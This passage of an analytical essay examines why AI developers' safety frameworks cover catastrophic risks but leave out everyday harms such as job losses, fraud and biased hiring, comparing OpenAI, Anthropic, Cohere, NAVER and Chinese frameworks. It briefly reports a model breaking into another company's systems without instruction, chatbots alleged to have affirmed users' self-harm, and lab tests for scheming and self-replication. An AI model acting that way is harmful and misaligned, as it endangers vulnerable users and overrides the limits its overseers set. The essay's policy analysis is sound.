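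Some harms are hard to assign to any team because they don't result from one customer breaking a rule. If a thousand firms use AI models to replace clerks, every firm may be following the usage policy and every model may be doing what it should. OpenAI reasoned similarly when it said that many of the challenges of persuasion need society-wide solutions.

A trust and safety team would have no rule to enforce against job losses, and Anthropic's main response to them is research. The company has published six editions of its Economic Index, which uses millions of anonymized conversations to track how people use AI at work. In June 2026 it committed $200 million to a fund for large research trials and for evaluating public policies. Such research may help governments choose better policies, but it doesn't save jobs by itself.

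A developer may be able to reduce its own contribution to a harm that it can't eliminate. For example, Anthropic uses hash-matching, which compares an uploaded image's digital fingerprint with those of known images, to find child sexual abuse material. The method depends on a shared collection that no chatbot company could easily assemble alone. People who are turned away can go to another service, but Anthropic uses the method because keeping the material off its own service is still worthwhile.

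Anthropic also says that no single company can keep catastrophic risk low, yet it kept those risks in its policy and separated its own plans from its recommendations to the industry. It could treat job losses or damage to public debate the same way. A company that needs help from others to limit a harm therefore has a good reason to make only a modest promise, but little reason to leave the harm out of its policy.

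A better argument for leaving job losses out is that a company can't learn much about them by testing a model before release. They depend on wages, what employers decide and how quickly people find other work. Anyone who wants to include them would have to say what a developer should do with a model that is very good at office work but otherwise safe. Holding it back would also deprive people of its benefits, and it isn't clear that an AI company should make that decision.

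### Changes to the rules

A company can change a usage policy whenever it likes, so critics may worry that it will quietly drop an inconvenient rule. *We're updating our Usage Policies* (2026) gave advance notice of OpenAI's November 2026 revision. It listed clearer protections for children and teenagers, requirements for high-stakes uses, approval rules for national security and law enforcement work, and limits on using OpenAI's models' output to train competing ones. The revision also introduced an approval requirement for "model-access intermediaries", presumably companies that pass access on to others. The list doesn't mention any change to the rule against harassment.

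OpenAI says it revises the rules to strengthen protection and to avoid being "overly restrictive". The second aim could lead it to weaken a rule, but readers can compare versions because the company links to the previous one. It also publishes a log of changes to the Model Spec on GitHub, a website for sharing code.

Reading the changes still takes work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thought the best approach was to go through a document comparing the old and new versions. He found that OpenAI had moved or reworded many passages, often piecemeal. He thought most of the small edits were improvements and that the new Spec resembled the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in hard cases.

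Frameworks aren't necessarily more stable than usage policies. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 lasted more than a year before the company replaced it. Over the same period, Anthropic issued five new versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, one of which removed its general promise to pause. These are different companies and most of Anthropic's revisions were smaller, but the comparison suggests that putting a harm in a framework wouldn't stop a company from rewriting the rule against it.

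### Changes in staffing

A company can also weaken a rule without changing it, by employing fewer people to enforce it. This is much harder for outsiders to notice than a change to the rule, because the wording of a ban on harassment, for example, doesn't show how many people review complaints.

The best-documented staffing dispute concerns the team for catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, cited a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams, with different people responsible for biology and cybersecurity. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, but Constantin argued that no single team now had a complete view of the risks.

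An OpenAI spokesperson told her, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report. Neither side disputes that senior people in existing teams are responsible for particular risks, but they disagree about whether there is still a Preparedness team.

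This dispute is weak evidence about how OpenAI staffs its work on fraud or harassment. But if outsiders can't easily tell whether a team for the gravest risks still exists, even though a published framework depends on its work, they are unlikely to notice cuts to the staff who review abusive accounts. Developers could easily answer this part of the objection by publishing how many people enforce their rules and how long a typical complaint takes to resolve.

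### Fast rules for frequent harms

The best argument for handling everyday harms separately is that they need rules a company can change quickly. OpenAI announced new protections for teenagers in a post listed under 30 October 2026 on its *Safety* news page. Engadget reported that the company would restrict practical information about weapons and security systems for teenagers, even if a question seemed harmless, but would still help those who wanted to prevent violence or find support. For users of all ages, OpenAI tightened the limits on reconstructing past mass attacks and comparing their scale in ways that could make an attacker more notorious.

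OpenAI could impose this restriction without first writing a threat model or showing that thousands of people might die. If the restriction proves too broad, teachers and parents will probably complain, and the company can adjust it. Frequent harms provide the evidence for such corrections. A developer that sees thousands of fraud cases a month can check whether a new classifier catches more of them, but it can't improve its safeguards against pandemics by trial and error.

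Monitoring for harms such as scams can tolerate more mistakes than monitoring for catastrophic risks. A system that stops nine out of ten scams is very useful, because nine out of ten potential victims keep their money. If it stopped the same share of groups trying to make a biological weapon, the remaining groups could still cause a catastrophe.

Speed has not always been enough. In 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly apologized because the company had not alerted police to alarming chat logs connected with a shooting in Tumbler Ridge. The difficulty was what OpenAI did with the evidence it had. A written rule for when staff must contact the police might have helped, although a company that reported every violent remark would invade many people's privacy and overwhelm the police.

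A developer also has to be able to see how people use its model. Customers can also use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic says that outside partners maintain their own systems for detecting child sexual abuse material. A developer that lets people download a model and run it themselves, as Meta has done with Llama, can't watch for scams or close anyone's account. Most of the protection for such a model has to come before release, when frameworks apply.

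Usage policies and trust and safety teams are least suited to dealing with biased hiring, even when the developer can see every conversation. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants is probably not breaking a rule on purpose, and each ranking may look reasonable. The bias appears only when someone compares many rankings, and the rejected applicants never see them. The developer has no abusive account to ban, so it would have to test the model and correct it, preferably before release. Anthropic researches discriminatory outputs, but it doesn't say how bad a result would have to be before it delayed or changed a model.

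## Developers and critics who reject the catastrophic focus

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses, puts biased hiring first among the example harms in its safety framework. Cohere (2025) describes a human resources manager who uses a model to summarize résumés. It rates the likelihood of discrimination as high because a large body of research describes the problem, and the severity as high because an applicant could miss out on a job. Cohere published version 1.0 of the framework in February 2025, and no later version seems to have replaced it.

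### Cohere's case for observable risks

In announcing the framework, Cohere (2025) wrote that it was "not focused on speculative risks" and would deal with the practical problems that businesses and governments face today. The framework itself is more measured. In it, Cohere accepts that possible future risks are important to consider, but says that studies of them often lack clear threat models and developed methods. It gives the example of research on biological weapons, which it says covered only access to information, not the other steps in an attack, and didn't systematically compare AI models with the internet.

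Cohere therefore concentrates on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". The "or" means that a danger that has never caused harm could still qualify if it is measurable. Cohere's disagreement with OpenAI is thus mostly about whether the tests are good enough, and the tests have improved since Cohere wrote this. For example, the randomized laboratory trial that Google consulted made the comparison with the internet that Cohere found missing. For hacking, there is now a real incident as well as better tests. After the breach at Hugging Face, it is no longer speculative that a model might break into another company's systems without being told to.

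Cohere illustrates its method with four harms:

| Harm | Cohere's example | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Summarizing résumés for hiring managers | High | High |
| Insecure code | Writing code for developers who manage company data | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual abuse material | Asking a writing assistant for abusive stories | Low | Very high |
| Malware | Asking a model for code to use in a cybercrime | Low | High to very high |

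The last two have low likelihood ratings because employers usually control what staff do with company tools. Cohere says the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot. The argument is reasonable for a company whose customers are banks and manufacturers, but OpenAI couldn't use it for ChatGPT.

Cohere's framework covers a wider range of harms than OpenAI's, but its rule for releasing a model is lenient. Cohere considers a model safe to launch if tests show "no significant regressions" from the versions it has already launched, so a new model that is exactly as biased as the last one would pass. Small increases in bias could also add up. If Cohere treated any rise of less than half a percentage point in biased rankings as insignificant, ten releases could raise the rate by almost five points without any model failing the test. Cohere promises to investigate and mitigate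 any regression it finds before deployment, which reduces this risk, but it sets no maximum level of bias.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Cohere came last with 8 percent. The criteria concern catastrophic risks, so the score doesn't measure how well Cohere prevents biased hiring. But it is fair to judge the framework on catastrophic risks, because Cohere presents it as part of its response to the Seoul commitments, and the UK Government lists Cohere among the companies that promised a framework focused on severe risks.

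### NAVER's change of direction

The South Korean internet company NAVER started with a catastrophic focus and moved away from it. In its first framework, NAVER (2024) grouped people's concerns about AI into "loss of control" and "misuse", and described misuse as deliberate manipulation of AI systems "to catastrophic effect". *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), published on 7 July, no longer includes loss of control and instead names three things to protect: life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination. NAVER considers each of these for its users, other members of society and what it calls the AI service ecosystem, which gives nine kinds of risk. Fraud and biased hiring both fit easily among them.

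NAVER gives three reasons for the new approach. It is putting AI into services that tens of millions of people use, such as shopping, and the same model can be riskier in one service than in another. Its services increasingly combine several models, including other companies', so tests of a single model can miss dangers that arise from the combination. South Korea's AI Basic Act also took effect in January 2026, and NAVER uses the law's definition of high-impact AI to decide which services need the most care.

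If a service falls in one of those areas and could have a high impact, NAVER assesses it before launch and keeps evaluating it afterwards. A general service with a narrow use and a low impact gets basic safety measures, and NAVER deals with problems after launch. The company doesn't say how much harm makes an impact "high", so outsiders can't predict which results would lead it to withhold a service.

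NAVER doesn't explain why it dropped loss of control. A company that builds services partly from other developers' models could reasonably leave that danger to whoever trains the strongest models. However, NAVER says its services are starting to reason and act autonomously within limits set by users, which makes the omission harder to defend.

### Wider frameworks in China

In China, a research laboratory and a standards body have written wider frameworks, while several leading companies have published none. AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Shanghai AI Laboratory developed with Concordia AI, covers four risk domains. Two of them, misuse and loss of control, resemble those of American developers, although loss of control explicitly includes a gradual reduction in human oversight. The third is accidents, such as an operator's mistake that leads to cascading failures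 in critical infrastructure. The fourth is systemic risk, which arises when AI no longer fits a society's economic and political institutions.

The laboratory's tests are narrower than its definitions. They cover hacking, biology and chemistry, persuasion, scheming, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and fraud by groups of AI agents. None directly measures whether a model would strain a country's institutions. This lends some support to developers who say that societal harms are hard to test for, though the laboratory didn't treat the difficulty as a reason to leave those harms out. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes how the laboratory applied an earlier version of its framework, with "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" for early warnings.

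Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that the standards body's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 reflects growing worry about both the abuse of open-source models and loss of control. The body has since issued version 3.0, which Gabriel Wagner covered in the newsletter *AI Safety in China* in September 2026.

Neither document is a company's policy on what to release. In July, the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, reported that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had not published a safety framework, although Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai) had promised one in Seoul. So while the Chinese frameworks show what a wider list of risks can contain, they aren't evidence that a developer would delay a product because of it.

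### A value judgement in technical language

OpenAI, Cohere and NAVER all work with large language models, yet they drew up very different lists of harms. The difference comes partly from their businesses and partly from their judgments about which harms matter. Experiments can show whether a model helps a novice make a weapon, but deciding whether a thousand deaths are worse than a million unfair job rejections takes a value judgment. OpenAI defines severe harm by deaths, grave injuries and financial losses, so a violation of people's rights counts only if it also causes enough of these.

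Critics can therefore argue that developers present a moral choice as a technical one. Words such as "threshold" and "criteria" suggest that evidence determined which risks are covered, but someone first had to decide which harms were worth measuring. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue that a capability can enable severe harm even if it doesn't meet three of OpenAI's five criteria, which require risks to be measurable, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. On this view, those criteria let OpenAI exclude dangers without showing that they are less grave.

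The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives the developers' joint answer. The Forum says that many developers already manage a broad range of risks, and that frameworks provide "an additional layer of scrutiny" where conventional methods may not be adequate. Nuclear energy, finance and national security also separate manageable risks from those that need exceptional precautions. Under this defence, a developer can consider discrimination important and still leave it out of a framework because other methods suit it better.

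Developers can put catastrophic risks first without treating other harms as unimportant, just as a hospital can treat heart attacks before broken wrists. But the hospital's order of treatment still rests on a judgement about what matters most, and patients would object if it never treated wrists. The Frontier Model Forum partly concedes that values are involved, saying that deciding how to balance risks and benefits requires "inclusive public discourse" and input from varied groups to represent "collective priorities". In practice, each developer decides for itself. OpenAI at least publishes its definition of severe harm, so people who disagree with the choice can see what they are disputing.

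### How much OpenAI's framework asks for

Coggins and colleagues also examined the text of the Preparedness Framework. They started with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the research literature into 24 categories, and checked which categories OpenAI prioritizes. They then used affordance theory, the study of how objects make actions easier or harder, to grade how strongly the framework pushes OpenAI to act. A provision might "demand", "request", "encourage" or merely "allow" an action.

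The paper found that the framework does not demand evaluation in any of the 24 categories. It requests some evaluation in three and some research in another three. In the remaining 18, which include fraud, discrimination and loss of privacy, it only allows evaluation.

The figure of three in 24 makes the framework look narrower than it is. One of the three categories covers cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm together, while the other 21 include AI welfare and environmental damage. A company could cover half the categories and still miss the danger of a pandemic. Coggins and colleagues base their finding that OpenAI demands nothing on the argument that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file" and that OpenAI's chief executive can bypass it. Hardly any voluntary policy could demand anything by that standard.

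Their analysis of who makes decisions at OpenAI is more useful. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can make decisions without it. The board can reverse a decision. The group also aims for measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk of severe harm. A narrow scope would be easier to defend if the people assessing the few risks it covers were more independent of the people who want to release the product.

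Coggins and colleagues also object that OpenAI released its o1 model after rating it Medium for persuasion. They say such capabilities have allegedly contributed to deaths, and one of the reports they cite concerns a teenager's suicide. But a Medium rating meant roughly that a model could write as persuasively as an ordinary person, which is little evidence of how a chatbot treats someone in distress. If the allegation is true, it mainly shows that OpenAI's old persuasion scale was the wrong measure of this danger.

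OpenAI can reply that it tests for much more than the framework covers. Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that it evaluated two later models, o3 and o4-mini, for problems including bias, hallucinations and disallowed content. But they point out that the framework has no guidelines on what safeguards a bad result in those tests would require.

### Harms that are already happening

Critics of the catastrophic focus can point to people who have already been hurt. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits against companies including OpenAI and Google, in which families allege that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm. It also describes the use of AI to choose targets in the U.S. military campaign against Iran. When journalists asked Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he didn't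 know how the military had used the system, but that the use didn't "even violate our red lines" because a human made the final decision. Whatever Claude's role, a strike on that scale would be far less severe than the examples in Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk.

It is harder to show that attention to catastrophes causes neglect of such harms. If it did, companies with the best frameworks might be expected to do worst on current harms. The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on both:

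| Company | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | C- | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
| Z.ai | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- |
| DeepSeek | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F |

The three companies with the best grades for their frameworks also have the best grades for current harms, which is weak evidence that companies don't generally give up one kind of safety to get the other. It is weak because rich companies can afford to work on both, and because the grades for current harms cover matters as different as watermarks and military use. Meta, with a middling framework and a poor record on current harms, fits the critics' account better. The critics' argument may apply better to legislators, some of whom have copied the developers' focus into law.

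Developers also say that a short list lets them handle the gravest risks well, but the evidence for this is weaker. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the best framework, Anthropic's, a score of 34 percent, and the median score was 18 percent. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that the leading frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide. A developer that leaves out fraud to concentrate on bioweapons should be able to show better results on bioweapons than these.

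### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A more cynical explanation for the short lists is that companies chose harms that would rarely delay a product. Citing research by Leslie and colleagues, Coggins and colleagues similarly suggest that the whole system of voluntary frameworks may partly be an attempt to avoid outside regulation.

Internal documents would be the best evidence of a company's motives. A memo that recommended dropping a risk category because covering it could delay a launch would largely settle the question for that company. No such memo seems to be public, although California's lawsuit against OpenAI could lead to the release of internal papers. For now, outsiders have to infer motives from what companies do.

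OpenAI had rated o1 Medium for both persuasion and biological and chemical weapons before it dropped persuasion from its framework and kept the weapons category. Under its first framework, a High rating for persuasion could have blocked a release, which makes the timing look suspicious. But if OpenAI had only wanted to avoid delays, it would have had the same reason to drop both categories. A cynic could answer that dropping bioweapons would have caused a much bigger scandal.

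Anthropic's timing can also be interpreted in two ways. It removed references to cyber operations from its safety framework in February 2026, in the same half-year that its Mythos system began finding thousands of previously unknown security flaws. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos could write working attacks, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Anthropic could have used the missing threshold to justify releasing Mythos freely, but it restricted access.

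Comparing companies also gives mixed results. If the lists followed from purely technical reasons, they should be more alike. But five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list, Flynn and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind was adding manipulation to its own. These disagreements also count against the idea that the companies share a plan to exclude anything expensive. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all leave out ordinary fraud, discrimination and job losses, as would be expected whether they were sincere or not.

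Cohere's and NAVER's frameworks extend beyond catastrophic risks to include discrimination, but neither sets a level of discrimination that would block a release. Developers evidently avoid applying strict release rules to everyday harms. They may want to protect sales or avoid false alarms, though the risk of false alarms doesn't justify leaving published test results for lesser harms out of a framework. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish some of these results outside their frameworks, which makes it more plausible that the motive is avoiding false alarms, but they remain free to stop publishing them.

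### What the delays of 2026 show

The cynical explanation would be stronger if the frameworks had never delayed a model. Developers did hold back some models in 2026, but it is less clear that the frameworks were the reason. Anthropic restricted Mythos because of its hacking ability, for which the company's framework has no threshold. In June, Anthropic released a successor with safeguards, Fable 5, and within days the U.S. Commerce Department ordered it suspended on national security grounds. The Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. These were government decisions that a company's framework couldn't have prevented.

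OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning in August is a better example, because cybersecurity is one of its Tracked Categories. But the pause followed a breach, and OpenAI described its new approach as extending beyond the existing framework. Even so, both companies have lost time on important products because of hacking, so if OpenAI chose its categories because it expected them to impose little burden, it was mistaken.

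Companies have also given up business over harms outside their frameworks. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract after it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the company cares about such harms only when avoiding them costs the company nothing, but it also shows that a company can take a harm seriously without including it in its framework.

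Commercial pressure explains why developers weakened their promises better than it explains which harms they chose to cover. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as their models approached dangerous levels. Some cite competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if several well-funded companies in different countries stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify. A company could sincerely believe that pausing alone would achieve nothing, and it would also make more money by acting on that belief.

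### What company leaders say they fear

Amodei's public warnings go well beyond Anthropic's four thresholds. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), a 20,000-word essay warning that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). An AI-generated abstract of the essay in an online bibliography lists rapid job losses and unprecedented concentration of wealth among its subjects. A month later, Fortune (2026) quoted him as "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power was gathering in a few AI companies, "almost overnight, almost by accident".

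Amodei plainly thinks these dangers are serious, so severity can't explain why they are missing from the thresholds. Several of the other stated reasons are fairly convincing for job losses, because tests before release reveal little about them, governments have time to respond, and no AI developer controls taxes or benefits. According to the same abstract, the essay also calls for changes in economic policy and says technical solutions alone will not be enough. Amodei can fear mass unemployment and still think, without contradiction, that a framework for testing models is the wrong place to deal with it.

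Anthropic's limited treatment of concentrated power is harder to explain. Concentrated power could become irreversible, because people who hold enough of it can block attempts to take it back, and it could destabilize global systems, which is part of Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk. Anthropic addresses part of the danger with the internal usage policy that it expects developers to need once a model can automate research. But that policy concerns misuse of the model inside the company, while Amodei told his interviewer that he was uneasy about how much of the economy a few fast-growing companies might soon power. A threshold for that kind of concentration would have to limit Anthropic's own success, and none of the developers' seven stated reasons explains leaving out a harm that grows with the company's market share.
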